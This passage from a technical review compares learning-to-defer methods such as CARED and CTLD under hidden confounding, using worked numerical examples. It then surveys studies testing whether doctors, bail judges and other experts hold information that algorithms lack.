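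They found that the conservative costs always lead to a choice at least as good as the optimistic ones when the expert chose correctly, and that the reverse holds when the expert chose wrongly. A hospital that trusts its doctors would therefore prefer the conservative version.

A new patient has no recorded outcome yet, so the trained system can only choose the option with the lowest average cost among past cases with the same record. In the worked case at Γ = 4, patients the doctor treated have an average conservative deferral cost of 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1. For those she left untreated, it is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Each group is half of the total, which gives an average of −0.45. The averages for all the choices are:

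| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Treat | −0.125 |
| Do not treat | 1.25 |
| Defer, conservative | −0.45 |
| Defer, optimistic | 0.1125 |

Conservative CARED correctly defers. A network that minimised the loss perfectly would assign a probability of 0.55 to deferral and 0.45 to treatment. Optimistic CARED treats everyone and loses 0.2 per patient, like the zero-crossing rule.

The conservative version succeeds here partly because the ranges are wide. Suppose a randomised trial established that treating everyone averages exactly 1 and treating no one averages exactly 0.5. The cost of treating would then be 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, while the cost of deferring would still be −0.45. CARED would now treat everyone, even though the hospital knows more than before and the doctor still averages 1.2.

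This happens because the cost of treating compares treatment with no treatment, while the cost of deferring compares the doctor's results with those of the action she did not take. Neither cost compares the doctor with treating everyone, which is the comparison that matters. With the exact averages, CARED would defer only to a doctor who averaged more than 1.25, although any average above 1 should be enough.

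### What CARED's guarantee requires

Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that the lowest-cost choice gives a patient an outcome at least as good as the expert's choice and the zero-crossing rule's choice. The proof requires what they call valid ranges, meaning that each range contains that patient's own outcome under the action.

If a patient is better off with treatment and the expert treated her, the system could do worse than the expert only if not treating had the lowest cost. That can't happen, because the cost of not treating is at least Y(1) − Y(0), which is positive, while the conservative cost of deferring is at most Y(0) − Y(1), which is negative. If the expert left her untreated, the system either defers and matches the expert or treats her and does better. The system therefore also does at least as well as the zero-crossing rule, since both choose the right action when the ranges don't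 overlap, and the zero-crossing rule defers to the expert when they do.

The ranges limit averages, and individual outcomes can lie far outside them. In the worked case, the average outcome if everyone is treated lies between 1 and 1.75, but each individual outcome is either 0 or 2. Without treatment, the range for the average is 0.5 to 0.875, but each outcome is either 0 or 1. The condition therefore fails for every patient, even though both ranges contain the true averages. Ghoummaid and Shalit cite the proof by Oprescu and colleagues that B-Learner ranges are valid on average, but their own theorem needs a stronger property.

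The theorem also lets the system choose separately for each past case, using the outcome that followed. In the example with outcomes of 6 and 2, the best choice depended on what the expert had done. A router can't use that information for a new patient, because it has to choose before the expert acts.

These gaps can change the result. Suppose half of patients wear red slippers, and a doctor treats two thirds of them and one third of the rest. The true Γ is 2. Patients average 1 if everyone is treated, with a range of 0.75 to 1.25, and 0.5 if no one is, with a range of 0.375 to 0.625. The effect is clearly positive, so under the zero-crossing rule the system treats everyone and patients average 1. In conservative CARED, the average cost is −0.125 for treating and −0.19 for deferring. Deferring has the lower cost, so the system defers to the doctor, whose patients average 0.75. Patients do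 worse than under the zero-crossing rule, even though Γ is right and both ranges contain the true averages.

Ghoummaid and Shalit also prove that their loss is consistent and that its value on the training data approaches its value on new cases as the data grow. These results show that the system can learn to choose the option with the lowest average cost, but whether that option is best for patients depends on the costs themselves.

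### CTLD and the overlap between ranges

Li and colleagues object to CARED for a different reason. Its deferral cost includes the outcome of each past case, which varies with luck. In their example, the range is 5 to 15 without treatment and 8 to 18 with it. An expert treats two patients with this record, and their outcomes are 17 and 9. The conservative cost of deferring is 5 − 17 = −12 for the first patient and 5 − 9 = −4 for the second, so the network gets quite different signals from identical records.

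Their own method, causal-target-based learning to defer (CTLD), calculates a probability of deferral from the two ranges alone, dividing the length of their overlap by the length of their union. The ranges in the example overlap from 8 to 15, a length of 7, and together cover 5 to 18, a length of 13, so the probability is 7/13, or about 0.54. Identical ranges would give a probability of 1, and ranges that don't touch would give 0.

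CTLD also assigns a probability to each action, based on the distance between the midpoints of the ranges divided by the length of their union. Wider ranges therefore give probabilities that are closer together. In the example, the midpoints are 10 and 13, and the probabilities are 0.39 for no treatment and 0.61 for treatment. CTLD then trains a network to reproduce all three numbers and, for a new patient, chooses the option with the highest number.

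The two action probabilities add up to 1, while the deferral probability is separate. One action therefore always has a probability of at least 0.5, and the rule defers only if the deferral probability is higher than that action's. In the paper's example, treatment has a probability of 0.61 and deferral 0.54, so a network that reproduced these numbers perfectly would treat the patient despite the large overlap between the ranges. When the two ranges are equally long, the rule defers only if one is shifted from the other by less than about a quarter of their length. The ranges in the example have a length of 10, so the shift of 3 is too large for deferral.

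In the worked case, the ranges 1 to 1.75 and 0.5 to 0.875 don't overlap. The deferral probability is 0 and the probability of treatment is 0.77, so CTLD treats everyone. Raising Γ would not make it defer, because the deferral probability would stay below 0.08 even with no limit on hidden confounding.

Individual outcomes are a noisy signal, as Li and colleagues say, but the noise averages out over many cases, and the outcomes are the system's evidence of how well the doctor decides. CTLD avoids the noise by leaving out the comparison with the doctor. More data will make its ranges more accurate but will never let the router determine whether the doctor does better than a policy of treating everyone.

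The method's main guarantee has the same limitation. Li and colleagues prove that if the network comes close to minimising its loss, its policy performs nearly as well as one that follows the target probabilities exactly. In the worked case, that policy treats everyone and averages 1 per patient. CTLD could match it exactly and still miss the 0.2 per patient that the doctor would have added.

### A fixed reward for not deciding

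*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses an assumption in place of the human's results. When the system abstains, it receives the average outcome of choosing an action at random plus a fixed bonus, b. The system first uses half of the data to find the best policy and others that perform almost as well. It then considers abstaining in cases where one of the others disagrees with the best policy, and uses the other half of the data to choose among the resulting policies.

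The bonus makes learning faster. With known propensities, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall from the best policy that never abstains shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of past cases. Without the bonus, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Quadrupling the data therefore cuts the limit to about a quarter with the bonus, but only to about half without it.

In the worked case, choosing at random averages 0.75, so the bonus b is 0.45 for the doctor with a skill of 0.8 and 0.15 for the doctor with a skill of 0.6. Abstaining is better than treating everyone if b is above 0.25, which gives the right answer for both doctors. But Sawarni and colleagues assume no hidden confounding. Under that assumption, the better doctor's records suggest that treating everyone averages 1.6 and treating no one averages 0.8. Choosing at random would then average 1.2, exactly what she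 achieves, so her bonus appears to be zero.

They also offer a version that hands the abstained cases to an existing baseline policy and adopts the combined policy only if separate data show an improvement. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, it kept the rate of false claims of improvement at or below the intended 5%. It outperformed the alternatives with 1,000 or more cases, but a simpler method did better with 500 or fewer. The baseline is a rule based on the record, so the model doesn't cover a doctor who also sees the patient.

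### The rules compared

The table shows how high Γ must be before each rule hands over the patients in the worked case. The last of the five rules uses the sharp ranges to make the previous section's direct comparison between the lowest average for treating everyone and the doctor's known average.

| Rule | Doctor with a skill of 0.8 | Doctor with a skill of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-crossing | 9 | 4 |
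| CTLD | Never | Never |
| CARED, optimistic | Never | Never |
| CARED, conservative | 3.09 | 1.92 |
| Lowest average against doctor's average | 3 | 2 |
| *True Γ* | *4* | *1.5* |
| *Right choice* | *Defer* | *Keep* |

At the true Γ, every rule correctly declines to defer to the weaker doctor, but only the conservative version of CARED and the direct comparison defer to the better one. The zero-crossing rule and CTLD use the ranges to determine which action is better for the average patient, which at Γ = 4 is clearly treatment. That doesn't settle whether the doctor does better than treating everyone, and she can do so even if the hospital knows both averages exactly.

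The two questions are easy to confuse because hidden facts affect both. If a doctor responds strongly to something outside the record, the true Γ is larger, which widens the ranges, and she may also be worth consulting. But the ranges also widen when outcomes vary a lot or when doctors rarely took one of the actions. The methods normally apply the same Γ to every kind of record, so a wide range for one kind of patient is poor evidence that the doctor knows something useful about those patients.

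The direct comparison is simpler than CARED and has a clearer justification. If Γ is large enough, the average for treating everyone can't be below the bottom of its range, so the system keeps a case only when the algorithm is at least as good as the doctor. If the hospital later learns the exact averages, the comparison becomes the general rule from the first section. CARED's thresholds were close to those of the direct comparison in the worked case, but the example with exact averages shows that they aren't always close.

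Even the direct comparison can defer too often, as the previous section showed with the doctor who reacts to red slippers. Sharp ranges don't prevent this. Conservative CARED also wrongly defers to him, while optimistic CARED and CTLD keep the cases. Keeping them is right because this doctor has no useful information, but the same two methods also kept cases they should have deferred to a doctor who had it.

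### Tests with simulated experts

Ghoummaid and Shalit compared CARED with other methods using the synthetic data that Gao and Yin designed for ConfHAI. They ran ten trials, each with 2,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases. The true Γ was about 12, and they tried assumed values from about 1 to 55. CARED did better than the other learned policies and improved on the simulated human at every value. ConfHAI and Kallus and Zhou's method improved on the human only when the assumed Γ was fairly close to the true one.

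The hidden fact in this simulation was whether treatment would help the patient. This fact multiplied the human's odds of treating by about 12 for patients who would benefit and divided them by about 12 for the others. If the record alone gave even odds, the human would choose the better action about 92% of the time. Few real experts are likely to have such direct knowledge of what will work. A method that defers readily will do well in this test, so the results provide little evidence about how CARED handles an expert who reacts to irrelevant facts.

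The infant-health data gave a better test of whether CARED can learn where an expert is strong. Ghoummaid and Shalit hid one fact about the families, as in the earlier tests, and created an expert who always chose the better action when the mother had worked during pregnancy, which was true in 59% of cases. In the other cases, the expert repeated the action in the original data. They averaged the results over 1,000 simulated versions of the dataset, each with 470 infants for training and 75 for testing.

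CARED improved on the expert at every Γ Ghoummaid and Shalit tried. Its best results came when it deferred about 60% of cases, close to the share in which the expert was perfect. They take this match as a sign that CARED had learned the expert's strengths. The match alone would be weak evidence, since a system could defer the right number of cases and still choose the wrong ones. But CARED also did better than random deferral and the zero-crossing rule at the same deferral rates. CARED and the zero-crossing rule had the same estimated ranges, so CARED's advantage over that rule came from how it used them.

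The data recorded whether the mother had worked, so the router could identify exactly which cases the expert was good at. This made the test easier in one respect than many real problems. A hospital's records, for example, may not clearly mark the cases in which its doctors are most reliable.

Li and colleagues tested CTLD on the same two kinds of data. In ten trials on the synthetic data, it did better than nearly all the other learned policies and almost as well as a policy that always chose the right action. On 200 versions of the infant-health data, it again had a higher average outcome than nearly all the other learned policies, and it deferred less than a third as often as CARED. Better results with so few deferrals are a substantial advantage if an expert's time is expensive.

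That result shows that leaving out the expert's results need not hurt CTLD in practice. When the record already predicts the best action for most patients, an expert has little to add, and a rule that keeps most cases will do well. In the worked case, however, all the patients have the same record and half of them need the opposite action from the other half, so a rule that rarely defers will do poorly.

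CTLD's deferral rate also depends on λ, a training setting that controls how much weight the loss gives to deferral. In another test on 200 datasets, raising λ made the system defer more often, while the average outcome stayed high. Ghoummaid and Shalit suggest controlling CARED's deferral rate by adjusting Γ, since a hospital may know how many cases its doctors can handle but not how strong the hidden confounding is. This is practical, but Γ is then no longer an estimate of hidden confounding, and guarantees that depend on it being large enough may no longer apply.

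### Does CARED work when Γ is wrong?

Ghoummaid and Shalit report that their method, CARED, was robust to every Γ they tried on the synthetic data. But Li and colleagues ran the same simulation and report that CARED deteriorated significantly when the assumed Γ was far from the true one, while their own method, CTLD, remained stable.

Both groups ran their competitors' methods themselves, so differences in how they estimated the ranges or tuned the networks could explain the conflict. Ten trials may also be too few to settle it. An independent test that gave both methods the same ranges would be more informative than either result.

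The worked case suggests that CARED cannot be robust in general. If Γ is too high, the conservative version tends to defer, which is safe only if the expert is good. Ghoummaid and Shalit saw this tendency in the infant-health data, where CARED's results approached the expert's as Γ increased. If Γ is too low, CARED relies on estimates that hidden confounding has distorted. If a hospital set Γ to 2.5 for both doctors in the table, CARED would defer to the doctor with a skill of 0.6 and not to the one with a skill of 0.8, when it should do the opposite.

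## Evidence on whether human decision-makers know more than the record

The routing methods above help only if some humans have relevant information that never enters the record. Γ cannot establish this. In the worked case it is 4 both for the doctor with a skill of 0.8, who reacts to neck veins, and for the doctor who reacts to red slippers. To tell such doctors apart, researchers compare decisions with what later happened. They have done so in emergency rooms, bail courts and child-protection offices, and the results bear on three separate claims:

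- The human has relevant information that the record lacks.
- The human decides better with that information than without it.
- The human gets better results than the algorithm in cases that a router can identify from the record.

The doctor with a skill of 0.6 has relevant information but would do better to ignore it and treat everyone. A doctor can also gain from private information and still do worse than an algorithm that makes fuller use of the record. Deferral is justified only if the human gets better results than the algorithm in identifiable cases, and few studies test for this.

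### Swapping the judgements on identical cases

Suppose a hospital later scans every breathless patient, so it learns who had excess fluid whether or not the doctor gave the drug. Two patients have identical records, and the doctor treated the one with excess fluid and not the other. If she had relied on the record alone, she would have been just as likely to do the reverse. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turn this observation into a test:

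1. Pair past cases whose records are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the human's mistakes across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, exchange the two human judgements. Count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the previous step many times, say 1,000.
5. Find the share of repetitions in which the shuffled judgements did at least as well as the real ones, settling ties by a coin toss.

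A very small share means the real judgements fit the outcomes better than luck can explain. In the earlier notation, the null hypothesis is that the human's answer M is independent of the correct label L given X.

An exchange changes the number of mistakes only if the two patients differ in both judgement and outcome. In the worked case, 1,000 pairs would on average divide as follows:

| Doctor | Exchange adds mistakes | Exchange removes mistakes | No change |
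|---|---|---|---|
| Skill of 0.8 | 320 | 20 | 660 |
| Skill of 0.6 | 180 | 80 | 740 |
| Reacts to slippers | 125 | 125 | 750 |

The test therefore distinguishes judgments based on neck veins from judgments based on slippers. It also correctly detects that the doctor with a skill of 0.6 has private information, although she should not receive the cases.

If the paired records differ slightly, the doctor may have had a reason in the record itself to treat the two patients differently. Alur and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm is at most

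α + [1 − (1 − ε)^m] + 1/(K + 1),

where α is the chosen significance level, m the number of pairs and K the number of repetitions. The term ε is zero for identical records and grows as the human becomes more likely, on the basis of X alone, to have judged a pair one way round than the other. With ε at only 0.001 and 100 pairs, the middle term adds 9.5 percentage points, nearly twice the usual 5% level. The test works well on a record with a few coarse fields and badly on one with hundreds of measurements, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge.

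### What emergency doctors knew about bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency doctors decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, combines nine facts about a patient, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as a mistake if the patient died or returned to hospital within that time. About 42% of patients had one of these adverse outcomes.

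Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. The test needed many pairs because doctors admitted 86% of patients, so they rarely decided differently within a pair. With 100 pairs, swapping added mistakes in 5 and removed them in 1, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

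These doctors knew something beyond the nine facts, yet simple rules based on the score made more correct decisions:

| Rule | Admitted | Correct decisions | Adverse outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

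Whether the doctors or the score did better depends on how bad it is to send home someone who needed care. Per 1,000 patients, admitting everyone with a score above 1 would miss roughly 4 more such people than the doctors did and avoid roughly 52 unnecessary admissions. That rule is better only if a missed patient is less than about 12 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Admitting everyone with a score above 0 would miss as few patients as the doctors did, but would send home slightly fewer of those who didn't need to stay. The doctors were trying to miss almost no one, so their low accuracy of 55% is weak evidence that they used their information badly.

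It is less clear that the information was missing from the hospital's computers. The score sorts haemoglobin and blood pressure into a few bands, so two patients who match on the score's inputs can have different readings in their charts. The score also leaves out blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and may be mentioned in the chart. Alur and colleagues got similar results with other definitions of the recorded facts, but any such result applies only to algorithms limited to the facts used for matching. A model given the whole chart might have some of the information the doctors had.

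The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. If being in hospital made an urgent procedure more likely, adverse outcomes would be more common among admitted patients even if the doctor admitted patients at random, and the test would wrongly indicate that the doctor had private information. Alur and colleagues argue that this bias is small here, because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and because the data include patients who were sent home and came back. For the diuretic in the worked case, this problem would invalidate the test if the hospital recorded only how patients fared after treatment.

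### Groups of cases that no available model can tell apart

Routing patients requires identifying those the doctors know more about, which exact matching cannot do. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) reports 669 different combinations of the nine facts in a training sample of 2,893 of the same patients, and most combinations had only a handful of patients.

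Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, form larger groups. They choose a class of models, such as all small decision trees, and divide the cases into groups within which none of those models can predict the outcome. A group S is α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), L | X in S)| ≤ α.

The covariance, Cov, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so a small α means that no model in the class is much help in predicting who in the group will have the outcome. If the human's judgements still vary with the outcome within the group, they contain predictive information that these models cannot provide.

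Alur, Raghavan and Shah also prove a lower bound on how much the judgements improve prediction. Within each group, they fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the human's judgement. The average squared error of that line, plus 4 × Cov(L, M)², is at most the error of any model in the class plus 2α. In the worked case, all the patients form one group and α is 0. A model can only give everyone a 50% chance of excess fluid, so its squared error is 0.25. With the judgements of the doctor whose skill is 0.8, the prediction becomes 80% or 20% and the error falls to 0.16. The covariance is 0.15, so this improvement of 0.09 is exactly what the theorem guarantees. For the doctor whose skill is 0.6, the improvement is 0.01, which is too little to change whom to treat.

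Their test on chest X-rays shows that experts can use information in the record that no model in a class captures. They compared three radiologists with eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition at diagnosing a collapsed lung on 500 X-rays, and treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct diagnosis. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But in 148 cases, all eight algorithms diagnosed a collapsed lung, while the three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the healthy patients in that group. The radiologists had seen only the X-rays, which the algorithms also had, so the radiologists' advantage was a model gap that another algorithm might remove.

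A router could find these 148 patients in advance by checking whether the algorithms agree, but it is less clear that it should send them to a radiologist. Alur, Raghavan and Shah measured performance with a correlation that is zero for any rule that gives everyone the same answer, as the algorithms did here, so a radiologist needed only some ability to tell these patients apart to score higher. The radiologists missed 16%, 27% and 7% of the patients who had a collapsed lung. If all mistakes count equally, the first radiologist is right more often than the algorithms only if fewer than 73% of the group have the condition.

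In another of their tests, people looked at photographs of teams that had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The algorithm used 33 facts extracted from each photograph, such as the number of people. It was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best-trained set of human guessers. Even so, within every group of photographs that decision trees of limited depth could not separate, the human guesses carried information about whether the team had succeeded. The humans saw more than the algorithm's record contained, but a model that processes the whole photograph would have access to the same information.

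The 2024 study of bleeding patients comes closest to testing the routing this requires. With small decision trees as the class, Alur and colleagues reduced the 669 combinations to seven groups, and the doctors' decisions remained informative within them. Across 724 new patients, adding the doctors' decisions lowered the average squared error only slightly, from 0.144 to 0.136, and the difference was not statistically significant.

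They then considered admitting everyone, discharging everyone or deferring to the doctor in each group, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy defers in six groups and automatically admits the group at highest risk. It automates 7.6% of decisions and gives the same results as the doctors, who had admitted everyone in that group anyway. Another defers in only one group, the one where the doctors' judgements added most:

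| Policy | Decisions automated | Adverse outcomes admitted | Other patients admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer in six groups | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Defer in one group | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

If the new patients had adverse outcomes at the overall rate of 42%, the second policy would miss about seven more people than the first and avoid about 98 unnecessary admissions. Under clinical guidelines, automatic rules should catch at least 99% of adverse outcomes, so Alur and colleagues warn that the second policy may not be suitable for real use. Its figures may also be too favourable, because the researchers compared all the policies on the same 724 patients, and the best result among many is usually partly due to luck.

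### Measuring what the information is worth

A statistical test can detect information that is too weak to matter. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman (2025) measure its value in payoffs instead. Let R(V) be the best average payoff that anyone could reach with the information V. The value that human judgements add to an algorithm's predictions is

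R(predictions and human judgements) − R(predictions).

In the worked case, this gives the same results as Shah and colleagues' decision value. To estimate decision value, an analyst trains one model to predict the outcome from the algorithm's predictions and another that also uses the human judgements. The analyst then chooses the best action under each model and compares the payoffs on past cases.

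Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use the same comparison to check for private information. If the best payoff from the recorded facts and the human's decisions together exceeds the best payoff from the recorded facts alone, the human seems to have used information outside the record. With images or text, they first sort the records into clusters to avoid overfitting. Clustering can make the human appear to have private information because it discards recorded detail. For example, if an analyst replaced exact ages with ten-year bands, a doctor who used exact age would seem to know something outside the record.

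How much a model's information overlaps with a person's matters as much as how accurate each one is. Guo, Wu and colleagues built two models of house prices with nearly equal average errors, 14.3% and 14.5%. The first used two facts that people in the experiment could not interpret, and it could reduce the error of their own estimates by 4.6 percentage points, while the second used only facts they understood and could reduce it by 2.0 points. Amin and colleagues explain more generally that a model can improve by getting better at what the human already knows. Likewise, a doctor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to what she would add to a good model, because her accuracy may come from information the model already has.

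Guo, Wu and colleagues also measured the value of radiologists' written reports alongside five image models. They trained the models on 12,228 chest X-rays and judged both the reports and the models against two blood tests for heart problems, which avoids judging radiologists by other radiologists' opinions. For every model, the reports and the model's predictions together were more informative than either alone. As with the competition X-rays, this does not show that the radiologists had information from outside the image, because a model's prediction leaves out much of what the image contains.

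When 5,524 online participants and an AI assessed whether videos were deepfakes, the participants' judgements and the AI's predictions each contained information the other lacked, but in very unequal amounts. The judgements contained only about 15% of the total value available from the participants, the AI and seven recorded features of the videos, while the AI's predictions contained about 65%. The participants relied less than the AI on whether a face flickered and more on whether the video showed someone with dark skin.

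All these figures, like Shah and colleagues' decision value, describe what an ideal decision-maker could gain, so deferral may achieve less than that. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that its own similar measure also describes an ideal decision-maker's gain.

### Outcomes that exist only for people whom judges release

The emergency-room study could follow patients whom doctors sent home. In bail cases, court records show missed hearings and new arrests only for defendants whom judges release before trial, a limitation known as the selective-labels problem.

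This is an extreme form of the confounding problem from earlier sections. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge notices something worrying about half of them and detains those 50. Of the 50 released, 10% miss a hearing, while 40% of those detained would have missed one if released. An algorithm trained on the court's data predicts that 10% would miss a hearing if everyone were released, when the true rate is 25%.

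*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) reduced the problem by using differences between judges in New York City. Courts there assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more people than others. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter one 80 of a similar 100. The algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. The lenient judge released the remaining 80, so the researchers know what happened and can compare them with the 80 the stricter judge released.

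In a policy simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to about 25% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to about 42% without increasing crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the record. This model reproduces a judge's usual response to recorded facts and leaves out the response to everything else. It did better than the judges, which suggests that on average they were treating noise as useful information.

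This is strong evidence about the average judge. But a few judges could still have useful information, or most judges could have it in a few kinds of case.

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) examines whether private information or unusual priorities could explain judges' apparent mistakes. Suppose a judge has the same priorities for two groups of defendants, but 40% of those she releases from the first group miss a hearing, while at most 30% of those she detains from the second would have. She could have done better by her own standards by detaining some of those she released from the first group and releasing some of those she detained from the second. This pattern would not occur if she had correctly predicted the risks from the record and anything else she knew. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic prediction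 mistakes of this kind. The conclusion depends on assumptions about which facts may affect a judge's priorities and about how detained defendants would have behaved. It doesn't rule out useful private information, because a judge can have such information and still misread the record.

### Judges who override an algorithm

The most informative field study of private information is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), which analyzes judges individually. It covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations.

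A judge may override the algorithm only because she wants to release more or fewer people. To account for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's rate of misconduct, meaning missed hearings or new arrests, with the rate the algorithm would have had if it released the same share of defendants. They had to estimate the algorithm's rate because judges had detained some of the people it would have released. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% have a misconduct rate of 16% among those released, and judges who release 90% have a rate of 18%. A straight line through these points reaches 20% when everyone is released. Since judges receive cases almost at random, 20% is a reasonable estimate for the whole group.

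By this measure, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. About 90% did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. This result depended on random assignment. If the researchers had allowed for every possibility from all the detained defendants behaving well to all of them misbehaving, the share of judges who did worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

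Angelova and colleagues found that the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. To find the source of the difference, they built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, and the worse judges did worse than theirs. Both groups were responding to something outside the algorithm's data, but it improved only the better judges' decisions.

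The worse judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else who was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, and this did not reduce misconduct. In a survey, the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups hardly differed in experience or political affiliation.

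Angelova and colleagues estimate that about one judge in ten beats the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify which ones. This is a problem for a court that wants to defer cases, because sending them to an average judge would increase misconduct. The study also measured each judge's overall results after seeing the algorithm's advice, so it doesn't show how judges would do if they were handed particular kinds of case without that advice.

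The judges' extra information may also be easier to record than a doctor's impression of a patient. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and spent less than five minutes on the hearing. The report included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, homelessness, and an officer's note that a defendant showed signs of mental illness. The algorithm was a simple points system from before 2020. A current model could read the same report, which might shrink the better judges' advantage.

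Most other studies that Angelova and colleagues cite also find that overrides do harm on average. Hiring managers who often overruled a test ended up with worse hires, and many doctors who departed from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. Angelova and colleagues mention a possible exception. Doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more, but this finding does not show that they were healthier as a result.

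### Heart attacks and child protection

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied which emergency patients doctors test for a heart attack. The selective-labels problem applies here too, because only a test shows whether a patient had an untreated blockage. But a serious blockage often has visible effects later, so they also tracked which untested patients went on to have a heart attack or die. Their algorithm identified many high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested.

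If those doctors had seen a good reason not to test, the untested patients should mostly have been fine, but they had adverse events, including deaths, at high rates. Doctors also tested many low-risk patients who did not benefit. Testing rates varied between shifts for reasons unrelated to who came in, and comparing shifts confirmed both kinds of mistake. Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute these mistakes partly to doctors relying on too few facts and on obvious symptoms such as chest pain. The algorithm was better at judging the patients whom doctors misjudged, and a router could identify those patients from the record. Doctors may still have known something useful about other patients.

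Evidence from child protection is more favourable to humans, though it is unclear whether private information explains the result. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines workers who answer calls about possible maltreatment and decide which to investigate. An algorithm showed them risk scores, some of which were wrong because of a technical fault. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

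So these workers could tell, to some extent, when the algorithm had failed. But the correct score used only recorded facts, many of which workers could look up themselves, so they might have caught the errors from the record, from what the caller said, or from both. The result is a good reason to keep a human who can notice faults, but it does not show that the workers would beat a correctly working score. Comparing outcomes cannot easily settle that either, because an agency learns much less about families it never investigates.

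People who know that a model lacks some facts may still not use those facts well. In an online experiment, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) prompted people to think about relevant facts that a model did not have. The prompts changed how people combined those facts with the model's output, but did not reliably improve their predictions.

### When the recorded outcome is not the human's goal

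Every study above evaluates human decisions by an outcome that someone chose to record. Bail decisions are relatively easy to evaluate this way, because the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests, or only arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This makes it less likely that the worse judges were skilfully pursuing a different permitted aim. New arrests are still an imperfect record of new crimes, because they also depend on where the police look.

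Other institutions have no single goal to check decisions against. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes research on housing vouchers, where the priority rules mix health needs, ties to the local community and ideas about who deserves help. If a caseworker gave a voucher to an applicant with a lower predicted benefit than others, the data alone could not show whether she had made a mistake or was following one of these priorities.

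These tests can miss private information completely when the decision-maker's goal differs from the one being measured. Suppose a judge learns from a conversation which defendants care for young children, and releases them more often because jail would harm the children. If caring for children is unrelated to missed hearings, swapping her decisions between cases with identical records would not change her error rate, and a model of her usual decisions would do as well as she does. Every test in this section would give the same result for her as for the doctor who reacts to red slippers, even though she knows something that matters and acts on it for a reason.

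## Using the human's judgement as an input instead of handing over the case

A router assigns each case to either the algorithm or the human, so the human's information goes unused whenever the algorithm keeps a case. The algorithm can instead ask the human what they would do, treat the answer as evidence about U, and then choose an action.

Suppose the doctor in the worked case misunderstands what swollen neck veins mean and picks the better action only 20% of the time. She averages 0.3, while treating everyone averages 1, so a router should never send her a patient. But she wants to treat 20% of the patients who have excess fluid and 80% of those who don't. A system that does the opposite of what she wants picks the better action for 80% of each group and averages 1.2.

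The doctor with a skill of 0.8 averages 1.2 by herself. Her choices contain exactly as much information about excess fluid, but she also acts on it correctly. Asking for her opinion and then following it gives the same result as deferring to her. A person who decides badly can therefore still have valuable information, but the system can't capture that value by deferring to them.

### Learning from what people intend to do

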